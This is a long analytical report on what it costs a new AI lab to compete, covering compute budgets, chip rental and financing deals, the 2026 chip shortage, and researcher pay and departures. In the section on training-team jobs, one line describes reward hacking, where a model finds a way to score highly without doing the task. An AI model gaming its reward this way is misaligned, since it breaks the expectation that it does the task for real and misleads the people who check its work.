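R&D compute is the largest expense at all three companies. Inference spending depends on how many customers a company has, so a new lab with no product can start by spending almost nothing on it. MiniMax and Z.ai are the more useful comparisons for a new lab because their spending runs at roughly $420 million and $620 million a year, about what a start-up with a billion dollars might spend.

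Their figures come from listing documents, whereas Anthropic's come from press reports and are less reliable. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's total expenses by adding a projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion, and inferred the cost of inference from a reported gross margin of 40%. Anthropic has since filed its own listing documents. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025, which would put total expenses above $12.5 billion. The $5.2 billion loss excluded depreciation and some other costs, possibly including pay in shares, which companies often leave out of such figures. These exclusions may explain much of the gap. With the higher total, R&D compute would be about a third of Anthropic's expenses instead of 42%.

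The compute figures look about right. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the filing, Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's full-year figure of $6.8 billion would mean it spent $2.4 billion in the last quarter, which is plausible for a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

The two Chinese companies spend a smaller share of their money on staff than earlier work would suggest. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of it including equity, or 19% to 33% without. Computing hardware took 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%. Cottier and colleagues had no payroll data, so they counted the people credited on each model, assumed most had spent around a fifth of their time on it, and multiplied by typical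 pay of about $330,000 a year.

These percentages cover the development of one model, so a fair comparison excludes inference and other costs. Staff account for 25% of the remaining spending at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, even counting employees who do no research. Anthropic's share is at most 41%, because the $2.9 billion includes everything from rent to marketing. The older estimates probably overstate the share of staff today, since they assumed fewer experiments and counted hardware at depreciation rather than rental prices. Pay for top researchers, though, has risen far above $330,000.

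The share of OpenAI's R&D spending that goes to compute may even have fallen. TechSpot reports that the company's R&D expenses rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, and that $10.59 billion of the 2025 total went to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier. If the Microsoft payments were mostly for R&D compute, that is 55% of the total, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 64% for 2024. Some of the rest went to other cloud companies, but much of it was presumably pay, including shares.

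### How fast the leaders' spending grows

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which puts annual growth in compute spending at about fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

Anthropic's compute spending grew even faster within 2026, from about $3.4 billion in the first quarter to about $5.6 billion in the second and $9.9 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure is from Sacra, and the first two are calculated from its total of $18.8 billion for the first nine months and its ratio of revenue to compute for the second quarter. Most of the money went into research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the share spent on serving customers in the first half of the year at less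 than a third.

Some of the increase reflects higher prices. According to the amended filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), $5.0 billion of the third quarter's compute came under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than the company's multi-year contracts. About half of the quarter's compute was therefore unusually expensive, and Anthropic's stock of chips probably grew more slowly than its compute bill.

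Compute rose from about 52% of Anthropic's operating expenses in the second quarter to 56% in the third, while total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations, compute would have been 64% of third-quarter expenses.

OpenAI's total costs rose from $12.48 billion in 2024 to $34 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Epoch AI reports that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to R&D, and that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 compute budget.

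This growth can't continue indefinitely. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a lab whose compute grows faster than that has to take a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier labs, so they still have room to increase their share. Anthropic already has $895 billion in future commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of that total, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026.

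A new lab's fixed budget shrinks relative to the leading labs' budgets while the lab is spending it. If the leaders' budgets grow by a factor of three to four each year, they will be nine to sixteen times as large by the end of a two-year plan.

### What a billion dollars buys

Suppose a new lab has $1 billion to last two years. It employs 60 people at an average cost of $2 million a year each, including taxes and benefits, and spends everything else on renting H100s. It has no customers and no other expenses. Staff cost $240 million over the two years, which leaves $760 million for compute.

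At $3 an hour, between the prices of actual deals and the advertised prices of October 2026, $760 million buys 253 million chip-hours. Spread evenly over two years, that is about 14,500 chips. If 15% of the compute money goes to the final run, a share between those of Z.ai and MiniMax, the run gets $114 million, or 38 million chip-hours. It would occupy the whole cluster for about 110 days. At 35% utilisation it amounts to

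38 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 ≈ 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is a little more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and about 14 times the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3. It is less than a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4, a model more than a year old. A 90-day run on 15% of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would use over 14 times as many chip-hours as the new lab's run. If the lab put its entire compute budget into a single run and did no experiments, it would still reach only about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

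The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Chips rented throughout | Final run, FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14,500 | 4.7 × 10^25 | 9% |
| Utilisation of 25% | 14,500 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 7% |
| $2 per chip-hour | 21,700 | 7.1 × 10^25 | 14% |
| $4 per chip-hour | 10,800 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 7% |
| 10% of compute money for the final run | 14,500 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 6% |
| 30% of compute money for the final run | 14,500 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 19% |
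| 120 staff | 9,900 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 6% |
| 60 staff at $5 million a year | 7,600 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5% |
| $150 million for data, offices and other costs | 11,600 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8% |

With 120 staff, a price of $4 per chip-hour, 25% utilisation and a tenth of the compute budget spent on the final run, the lab could train a model with about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. With 60 staff, $2 per chip-hour, 35% utilisation and 30% of the budget spent on the final run, it could use 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is twelve times as much but still less than a third of Grok 4's compute.

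The starting assumptions are somewhat generous. A utilisation of 35% is high for pretraining and far too high for reinforcement learning. If half of the final run's chip-hours went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the total would fall to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate also assigns the full 15% to a single model, whereas the shares for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai cover everything each company released in a year. Newer chips would raise the total.

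The final run's share is the assumption the lab controls most directly, and raising it is risky. In the basic plan, the lab spends $646 million on experiments and everything else before the final run. A run at a hundredth of the final scale costs $1.1 million, so the lab can afford several hundred of them, plus some larger tests. Doubling the final run's share would cut the budget for this earlier work by $114 million. That is worthwhile if the lab already knows what works. Otherwise, the lab may spend $228 million training a model with a poor recipe.

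The lab would need about $8.3 billion over the two years to afford a run of Grok 4's size with the same staff, prices and proportions. Few new labs have raised close to that much. The billion-dollar lab can spend $380 million a year on compute, a bit less than Anthropic spent in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $760 million a week, which equals the lab's compute budget for both years.

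If the lab instead spent the billion in one year, it would save $120 million in pay and could rent about 33,500 chips. The final run would be slightly larger, at 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and would take 55 days instead of 110. The model could be ready a year sooner, when it would have fewer strong competitors. But the researchers would have half as long to learn from their experiments, and the founders would have to raise money again within twelve months, possibly before they had a model to show.

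## How does a new lab get hold of enough chips?

In 2026 a new lab often can't rent as many chips as it wants at the going price, although the budgets so far assume it can. A founder with a billion dollars in the bank may find that no supplier has 14,500 connected H100s free, or that the only one that does requires a three-year contract and a large payment in advance.

### Why money alone doesn't deliver a cluster

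Chip makers can't raise their output quickly, so when orders exceed supply they decide who gets chips first. Large customers who order far ahead usually do best, which puts a company founded six months ago at a disadvantage. One of the bottlenecks is probably high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks next to an AI chip's processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that this memory made up 63% of the cost of a chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

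The chips also need a building with enough power. The electricity itself is affordable, since Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre implies a power bill of about $590 million a year. Getting the grid connection is much harder. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that an empty field cannot replace a site that already has a large power connection, permits and equipment. In spring 2026, the head of a cloud infrastructure firm said that customers had already taken all the power available through the end of the year, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*.

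A data centre can't use its chips without transformers and network switches, so a delay in getting either can leave expensive chips idle, even though both are a small part of the budget. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an Investing.com article, reports estimates from the brokerage Bernstein that transformers take about 5% of a data centre's budget and network switches about 3%.

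Starting from a bare site can take years, but installing the hardware is fairly quick once the building and power are ready. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to turn delivered hardware into a working service in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year.

Compute suppliers borrow to build capacity, so they want customers who will sign for several years and pay part of the price in advance. A new lab therefore has to commit to an amount of compute long before it knows how much it will need. Even Anthropic finds this difficult. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*.

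The lab then has to keep the cluster working. If each chip, with its share of the cables and power supplies, breaks down once every five years on average, a run on 14,500 chips has about eight breakdowns a day, and each one can stop the whole run. The software has to swap in a spare machine and reload the last saved copy of the model. If it saves a copy every hour and needs ten minutes to restart, the run loses about 40 minutes per breakdown, or more than a fifth of every day. If it saves every ten minutes and restarts in five, the loss falls below 6%. For a lab that spends $380 million a year on compute, the difference is worth about $60 million a year.

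### Renting by the hour or by the cluster

The simplest route is to rent chips by the hour from a cloud company. The lab pays for the hours it uses and can stop at any time, but this is the most expensive way to rent, and the supplier doesn't promise that chips will be available the next day. Hourly rental works well for first experiments and for generating attempts in reinforcement learning, but few suppliers will rent out the thousands of connected chips needed for a large pretraining run by the hour.

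For such a run, a lab usually reserves a cluster. Specialist clouds such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda build data centres mainly for AI and rent out blocks of connected chips, often for a year or more. Reserving lowers the hourly price, but the lab pays whether or not it uses the chips. If the supplier asks the billion-dollar lab for a quarter of its $760 million compute budget in advance, the lab pays $190 million before its first experiment.

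These contracts can be very large for a young company. In June 2026 Reflection AI agreed to pay SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, $150 million a month through 2029 for Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. If the payments began in July 2026, they add up to about $6.3 billion. FutureSearch estimates that Anthropic pays SpaceX about $3,800 per chip per month, or $5.20 an hour. At that price, Reflection would get about 39,000 chips, roughly equivalent in processing power to 100,000 H100s. It would pay only about $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, less than the going price of an H100, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar and the contract is long.

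SpaceX rents data centres to labs it competes with. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A lab that rents from a competitor could lose its chips if the competitor chooses not to renew the lease.

### Large cloud companies as suppliers and investors

Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent out chips too, and sometimes invest in the labs that rent them. Part of the investment may come as credits, which eventually run out and can be spent only on the investor's cloud, not on salaries. Google is a founding investor in Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop and its cloud partner, and will reportedly supply the lab's compute for at least the first year.

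A lab that uses a large cloud needs fewer engineers of its own to run the machines. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in February 2025, signed a bigger agreement with Google in April 2026 for GB300 systems. Google supplies the network, storage, software that assigns work to machines, and automatic repairs (Google Cloud, 2026). The network matters especially for reinforcement learning, because the lab must keep copying updated parameters from the chips that train the model to those that generate attempts. In early tests, training and serving ran twice as fast as on the previous generation of chips. A source valued the deal in the single-digit billions of dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026).

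In return, the lab finds it harder to switch cloud providers. Thinking Machines uses Google's database, storage and scheduling services, and would have to replace or adapt much of that software if it moved. SSI has used Google as its main compute provider since April 2025 and runs on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Code tuned for TPUs needs considerable work before it runs well on Nvidia hardware.

### Owned data centres and public compute

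A lab that owns its data centre keeps the profit a supplier would have made and controls the whole system, but it needs the most money at the start. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. At the same upfront cost per megawatt, even a 20-megawatt site would cost $760 million, the entire compute budget of the billion-dollar lab.

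Estimates of the cost of a gigawatt differ, partly because some count only the power for computing equipment and others count the whole site's. The $38 billion figure is for a site whose computing equipment can draw a gigawatt, built by one of the largest American cloud companies with Nvidia GB200 servers and run on grid power. Epoch AI uses a typical figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power in its database of actual sites, including $30 billion for computing hardware. A site that draws a gigawatt in total, including cooling and other overheads, holds fewer servers and costs about $30 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion.

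An owner also bears the risk that the chips age quickly. In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt of capacity costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of capital and spread over the life of the equipment. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the servers and network last only three years, and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven.

Public compute is the cheapest route. Governments and universities run shared computers, and researchers apply for time on them, usually for a specific project whose results they will publish. The amounts are small by the standards of a frontier lab. For comparison, Nvidia promised $1 billion for American science over five years, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*. If all of that money went to renting H100s at $2.74 an hour, it would pay for about 8,300 of them for the five years,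 shared among a whole country's scientists. Public compute can be very useful to academics, including safety researchers, but it won't be enough to train a frontier model.

### The Thinking Machines agreement

A new lab can also take money from a chip maker and use that company's chips. Nvidia is the main investor of this kind. In July 2026 it agreed to invest $5 billion in SSI, according to a source cited in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026). SSI expected the investment to increase its compute tenfold within a year, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

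The agreement with Thinking Machines came first and is the more ambitious. On 10 March 2026 Nvidia and the lab announced that they would deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, the generation of Nvidia hardware after Blackwell, to train the lab's models and run its products. They aimed to start in early 2027 and would also jointly design training and serving systems for Nvidia's chips. Thinking Machines had about 120 employees at the time and had raised little more than $2 billion, according to The Next Web's *NVIDIA makes ‘significant investment’ in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026).

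A gigawatt would greatly increase Thinking Machines Lab's compute. OpenAI had about 900,000 H100-equivalents for each gigawatt at the end of 2025, and Vera Rubin chips should do more work per watt. Thinking Machines released its first large model trained from scratch in July 2026. The lab's *Inkling* (2026) reports that the model has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. In principle, 900,000 H100s at 25% utilisation could do that in about 14 hours.

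Much less of the agreement is firm than the headlines suggested. Thinking Machines Lab (2026) and Nvidia published nearly the same text, and the only thing they describe as already done is Nvidia's "significant investment", of undisclosed size. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia had already invested in the lab in 2025 and did not disclose terms for the new deal. The early 2027 date is only a target, and the announcement doesn't give a price or site or say who will buy the machines. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) reported that the lab had "committed to use" a gigawatt, which is stronger wording than the companies used. There may be a binding contract that neither company has published.

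Nvidia's earlier plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, set out in a letter of intent, shrank to a $30 billion stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

### Who would pay for the gigawatt?

Thinking Machines can't pay for it out of its own funds. Epoch AI's estimate of the up-front cost is about nineteen times the $2 billion the lab had raised by March. If a supplier bought everything and charged the lab only the $8.5 billion annual cost, that $2 billion would last less than three months.

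The lab has been trying to raise more money. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the lab was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, with about half from Nvidia. The details came from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had told its investors about the talks. *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко) reports that the lab was still preparing the round on 6 November. Even if it raised another $6 billion and spent nothing on staff, the lab could pay for a gigawatt for less than a year.

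Someone other than the lab will therefore have to buy most of the hardware, probably with borrowed money. Anthropic's recent deals are a likely model. Investors committed $34.5 billion in loans to a company set up solely to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments go towards repaying the loans, and if it stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money by selling the machines.

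Broadcom, which earns money when customers install more TPUs, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the loans, up to a limit of $29 billion. Of that $30 billion, $24 billion pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion not covered by the promise pays 8.5%. At that rate, the $24 billion would have cost Anthropic $660 million more a year in interest. Broadcom's promise explains only some of the difference in rates, because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

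The buildings have separate loans. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the data centres and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Thinking Machines would find such loans harder to get. Anthropic had close to $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced its plans, while Thinking Machines had released one product, a service for customising models. Lenders would have to rely mainly on a guarantor, and Nvidia is the obvious candidate. It has considered guaranteeing a $250 billion loan for an OpenAI campus, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). In August, Dina's *Nvidia lines up Wall Street for a $500bn AI package* (2026) reported that Nvidia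 was also in talks with Apollo, Blackstone and other financial firms about a $500 billion package for AI infrastructure.

FutureSearch's median forecast is that Thinking Machines will have 0.7 gigawatts of dedicated capacity at the end of 2028, nearly two years after the target date for the first deployment. That seems reasonable, or perhaps a little high. The first systems could well arrive in early 2027, but a full gigawatt by then would need financing that nobody has announced.

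### The worry about circular financing

Critics call deals like these circular because Nvidia buys shares in a lab, and the lab spends the money on Nvidia chips. Nvidia's sales then look like evidence of demand, even though Nvidia has funded part of them itself. If the labs fail to earn enough, Nvidia loses the value of its shares in them and some of its best customers at the same time. The lab ends up with software built around Nvidia's chips and an investor that wants it to keep using them.

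One reply is that these investments are too small to create the demand. If Nvidia invested $3 billion in Thinking Machines and the lab spent it all on Nvidia hardware, that would cover about 8% of the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt. Outsiders would have to supply the rest, and they have good reason to check whether the lab can pay. Some do accept the risk without a supplier's protection, as did those who lent the $4.5 billion to Anthropic's leasing company. Nvidia could also probably have sold the same chips to somebody else, since customers wanted more in 2026 than the industry could deliver. An investment doesn't always tie a lab to one supplier, either. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, holds a stake in Thinking Machines through its venture arm.

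This argument is convincing for share purchases during a shortage but much less so for guarantees. A guarantee costs the supplier almost nothing while demand is strong, but the supplier has to pay when customers can't, which is also when chip sales would be falling. A guarantee on $250 billion of debt would be many times larger than any of these investments.

### How far ahead the leaders are

The table gives estimates for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The estimates cover the compute each developer used, whether it owned or rented the chips.

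| Developer | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed (1.9 gigawatts) |
| Google DeepMind | probably a little under 2 million | A guess at its share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Known sites, and an OpenAI memo that put its capacity at 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | probably less than OpenAI | Meta owned about 2.3 million, but used many for advertising and content feeds |
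| SpaceXAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Well-documented data centres |
| World total in operation | about 16 million | Chip sales, with a delay of three months for installation |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) warns that the figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain. The figure for OpenAI is less uncertain. It is nearly 120 times the billion-dollar lab's 14,500 and about 17 times what Reflection would get from its SpaceX contract.

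The leaders have since pulled further ahead. Outside forecasters cited by Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Because chips are also becoming more efficient, each company's computing power would roughly quadruple in a year, reaching nearly 7 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI. A gigawatt at Thinking Machines would then be less than a fifth of what either company has. FutureSearch's median forecast for Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's lab, is only 0.11 gigawatts at the end of 2028.

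The two leaders could also leave a smaller share of compute for everyone else. If they start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple what they have each year while the world total triples, their share will reach 40% in about two and a half years.

### The shortage of 2026

In late 2025 many people worried that AI companies were spending too much on data centres. By spring 2026 several frontier labs had told the journalist Reed Albergotti that they might have bought too little compute, either because demand had grown faster than they expected or because they had failed to secure power, chips or leases in time. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, wrote that supply chains were holding back even companies willing to spend irresponsible amounts.

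The leading labs began to ration compute. Anthropic tightened its customers' usage limits between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays and scheduled training around the busiest hours. OpenAI shut down its video model Sora, partly to free compute for other work.

The shortage affected new labs mostly by raising prices. The $760 million that the billion-dollar lab sets aside for compute would have bought about 447 million H100-hours at the October 2025 rate of $1.70 an hour. A year later, at $2.74, it would have bought 277 million, or 38% fewer. A lab that waited to be sure of its research plans therefore paid more than one that had signed a two-year contract in 2025.

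### Is money or supply the tighter limit?

Introducing a panel of speakers from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, The Information argued that capital, not compute, was becoming the main bottleneck. All three companies need a great deal of outside money to buy chips. McKinsey projects that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would cost close to $7 trillion. Even the richest builders are nearing the limit of what they can pay from their own income. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

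Epoch AI concluded that chip supply limits frontier labs more than money does, at least in the near term. Investors provided nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's plans, much of it arranged before the company's revenue took off in 2026. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts the same way by 2028. The rise in chip rental prices also suggests that supply is the main limit. If a lack of money had been the main limit on the whole industry, suppliers would have had idle chips and cut their prices.

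That evidence comes mostly from companies with billions in revenue. Most new labs have little or none, so money usually limits them more than the supply of chips does. The shortage makes this worse, because a supplier with enough demand to fill a data centre several times over will choose the customer who can sign for five years and show how it will pay. A new lab may therefore lose a cluster to a larger competitor even when it offers the same price per hour.

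## Why do a few researchers matter so much, and how do new labs recruit and keep them?

The companies that outbid a new lab for chips also try to hire its staff. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI hired three members of Thinking Machines Lab's founding team in one day in January 2026, six months after the lab raised about $2 billion. Companies compete for such people largely because a large training run is too expensive to repeat.

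### How judgement saves compute

The billion-dollar lab in the earlier budget can afford only one final run, at $114 million, so its researchers have to choose the recipe from small experiments. Testing one recipe at all five sizes, from a thousandth to a tenth of the final run, would cost about $17 million, so the lab's entire $646 million experiment budget would pay for 38 such tests. If one idea in ten works, the lab would find about four improvements. Researchers with better judgement, whose ideas work one time in five, would find about eight, and the first group would need another $646 million to match them. Both success rates are illustrative, because labs don't publish theirs.

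Experience matters even more once a large run is under way, because some problems appear only at scale. The loss can jump without warning several weeks in, or a faulty chip can return wrong numbers without crashing. A researcher who has seen a similar jump may know whether to skip a batch of data, go back to an earlier copy of the model or wait. Going back two weeks in this lab's 110-day run would waste about $15 million of compute.

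Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learned by doing the work and never wrote down. Papers usually describe the recipe that worked and leave out most of those that failed. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the knowledge spreads when researchers change jobs or talk to friends at other labs, or when outsiders work out a method from public hints.

Technical knowledge can spread quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, sometimes with several times less compute. Just knowing that a method works saves a competitor a lot of searching. The secrets a recruit brings from a leading lab may therefore be very valuable for a few months but worth little after a year,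 though good judgement about new ideas should last longer.

### The jobs in a training team

Training a large model takes several kinds of specialist:

- Pretraining researchers choose the model's architecture and size, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters.
- Data researchers collect text, remove duplicates and rubbish, and decide how much code, mathematics and ordinary prose the model sees.
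- Reinforcement learning researchers build tasks and checkers, and look out for reward hacking, where the model finds a way to score highly without doing the task.
- Cluster engineers keep thousands of chips busy and replace broken ones before they hold up the run.
- Evaluation researchers measure whether a new version is really better, and check that the test questions haven't leaked into the training data.

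In a small lab, one researcher may do several jobs. Thinking Machines Lab says that when it trained its Inkling model to use software tools, it randomly varied the tools and the format of their descriptions so that the model wouldn't come to depend on one set. That required thinking of the idea, building the variations, and testing whether they helped. If one person does all three, the lab needs fewer meetings but has a large gap to fill if that person resigns.

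### How small a team can be

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors in 2020. DeepSeek's report on V3, at the end of 2024, credits about 200 people, including data annotators and business staff. Thinking Machines had about 120 employees four months before it released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters in total.

None of these numbers measures the team that did the work well. DeepSeek lists its contributors alphabetically within each group, so a reader can't tell who led the project and who helped for a week. If each contributor had spent a fifth of a year on the model, roughly the share of time that Cottier and colleagues assumed for other developers, the total would have been 40 person-years. The true share was probably higher at a company as small as DeepSeek. Headcounts include recruiters, lawyers and people working on other products, but leave out contractors and the outsiders who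 write the free software that every lab uses.

Still, 100 to 200 people have been enough to train a strong model from scratch. The evidence that a much smaller team could do it is weaker. SSI, the best-known attempt, had not released a model by January 2026.

### What researchers earn

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year. Those at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000, which is about half as much even after adjusting for lower prices in China. Senior people at the big American companies earn far more, and the highest offers became public during Meta's 2025 hiring campaign.

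Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered to buy Thinking Machines. When its founder, Mira Murati, refused, he approached more than a dozen of her employees, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Reuters. The Journal reported that one of them, cofounder Andrew Tulloch, turned down an offer from Meta of up to $1.5 billion over at least six years.

That would be up to $250 million a year, which equals the combined pay of 700 junior researchers at OpenAI and is more than twice the annual payroll of the 60-person lab in the earlier budget. But the total depended on top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price. PYMNTS's *Meta Taps Thinking Machines Co-Founder to Boost AI Expertise* reported that a Meta spokesperson called the description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous". The figure is best read as the most the offer could have paid, if the Journal's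 sources were right.

Large labs can rationally pay more than small ones for the same person. Suppose a researcher's ideas make a lab's compute 5% more effective. That is worth $19 million a year to a lab that spends $380 million a year on compute, and $1 billion a year to one that spends $20 billion a year on research compute. A new lab therefore can't expect to outbid a company with fifty times its compute in cash, even if both judge the researcher's ability the same way.

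In mid-2025, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* compared AI labs to sports teams, with star researchers earning tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. It argued that talent had become the new bottleneck because compute was growing more abundant. Compute became scarce in the 2026 chip shortage, but pay for top researchers did not depend on compute being abundant. If anything, scarce compute makes it more important to choose the right experiments.

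### Why a high valuation helps with hiring

New labs compete for researchers mostly by offering shares. To hire a senior researcher from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, a lab may have to match a retention offer worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Leonis Capital report in Sina Tech. The number of such offers a lab can afford depends on how much investors value the company.

Suppose each senior recruit wants shares worth $100 million on paper.

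| Valuation of the lab | Stake per recruit | Stake for 30 recruits |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | impossible |
| $12 billion | 0.83% | 25% |
| $40 billion | 0.25% | 7.5% |

If each recruit receives $100 million in stock, ten recruits would own all of a company valued at $1 billion, while thirty would own less than a tenth of one valued at $40 billion. Founders therefore have a good reason to want a high valuation even when they don't need the money.

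A famous recruit can help a lab raise money at a higher valuation, which in turn helps it pay for the next recruit. Leonis Capital points out that new AI labs have no public milestones comparable to the clinical trial results that biotech investors can wait for. In late 2025, Thinking Machines sought money at a valuation of $50 billion, about four times its previous one, but did not complete the round. It had not published results that would obviously justify the increase.

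The shares are risky for the recruit. If the lab worth $40 billion on paper later sells for $4 billion, the $100 million stake becomes worth at most $10 million, and possibly much less, because investors often have the right to get their money back first. According to Radical Ventures, some researchers see a new lab with a large funding round as a fairly safe employer, while others think a high valuation without a product makes it riskier.

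Large companies can offer shares that are easier to sell, which few new labs can match. Kahn and Goldman reported that Google and Meta have offered large grants that vest early, meaning employees soon own the shares outright and can sometimes sell them within months. In January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both discussing stock market listings, and Anthropic has since filed for one.

### Compute as part of the offer

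Researchers also care about how many chips they will have. The billion-dollar lab has 14,500 chips for 60 employees, or about 240 each. It spends $6.3 million a year on compute for each employee, more than three times what it spends on the employee.

OpenAI had far more than that per researcher. If half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents went to research and development at the end of 2025, it would have needed about 3,500 researchers for the average to be as low as 240 each, and it probably had fewer. Even Radical Ventures, an investor in new labs, says the established companies still lead on pay and access to compute.

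The average can mislead, though, because large labs don't divide compute evenly among researchers. Managers reserve most of the chips for the main model and a few big projects, and somebody with an unfashionable idea may get very little. Leonis Capital thinks many founders leave when their employer gives a research direction less compute than they think it deserves. Investors then give them a research budget of their own. A new lab also has few customers to serve, so most of its chips are free for experiments.

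A new lab's most genuine advantage in recruiting is probably that it can let researchers help decide how to use its compute, even if it can't promise more compute than OpenAI. This offer depends on the lab's supply of chips, and Kahn and Goldman suggest that trouble getting enough of them may have contributed to the departures from Thinking Machines.

### The Thinking Machines departures

Tulloch was the first well-known cofounder to leave Thinking Machines. He joined Meta in October 2025, days after Thinking Machines launched Tinker, its service for customising models. A spokesperson said he had left for personal reasons. His terms with Meta are not public.

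Thinking Machines' larger loss came on 14 January 2026, when Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's product business, announced that Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz were returning to OpenAI. Zoph and Metz were cofounders of Thinking Machines, and Zoph was its chief technology officer. Simo wrote that the move had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). Murati named Soumith Chintala as the new chief technology officer the same day.

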